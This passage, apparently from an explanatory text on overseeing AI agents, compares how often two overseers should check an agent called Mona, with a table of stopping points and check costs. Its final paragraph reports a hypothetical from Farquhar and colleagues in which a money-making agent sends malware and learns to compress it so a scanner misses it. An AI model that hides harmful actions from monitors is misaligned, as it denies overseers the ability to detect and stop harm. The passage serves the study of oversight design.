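The best distance between checks depends on who makes them. The next table shows what happens if Vera or Sam compares each setting with the one at the last check. Values are rounded to the nearest unit.

| Settings between checks | Vera stops Mona at | True value | Sam stops Mona at | True value |
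|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 100 | Never | −1,500 |
| 2 | 202 | 100 | 602 | −304 |
| 10 | 210 | 100 | 210 | 100 |
| 50 | 250 | 94 | 250 | 94 |
| 100 | 300 | 75 | 300 | 75 |
| 200 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

For Vera, more frequent checks are always at least slightly better. For Sam, checks that are too frequent are useless, because the pain added since the last one is always too small for him to count. He does best with a gap large enough to make the harm visible but small enough to catch it early. Checking after every turn would also work if he compared each setting with all the earlier ones. He would then stop Mona at 204, one turn later than under the rule about refused options.

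Checks also take time and money. If each check cost one unit, Vera's 21 checks at intervals of 10 would leave about 79 units, while 5 checks at intervals of 50 would leave about 89. Checking after every turn would cost more than Mona could gain from the dial.

Mona does not try to deceive whoever checks on her, but an agent that learns from being stopped may find ways to avoid being stopped again. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is supposed to make money and discovers that it can do so by sending malicious software, which a scanner catches. If the agent's designers use the scanner's results as part of an ordinary reward, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.
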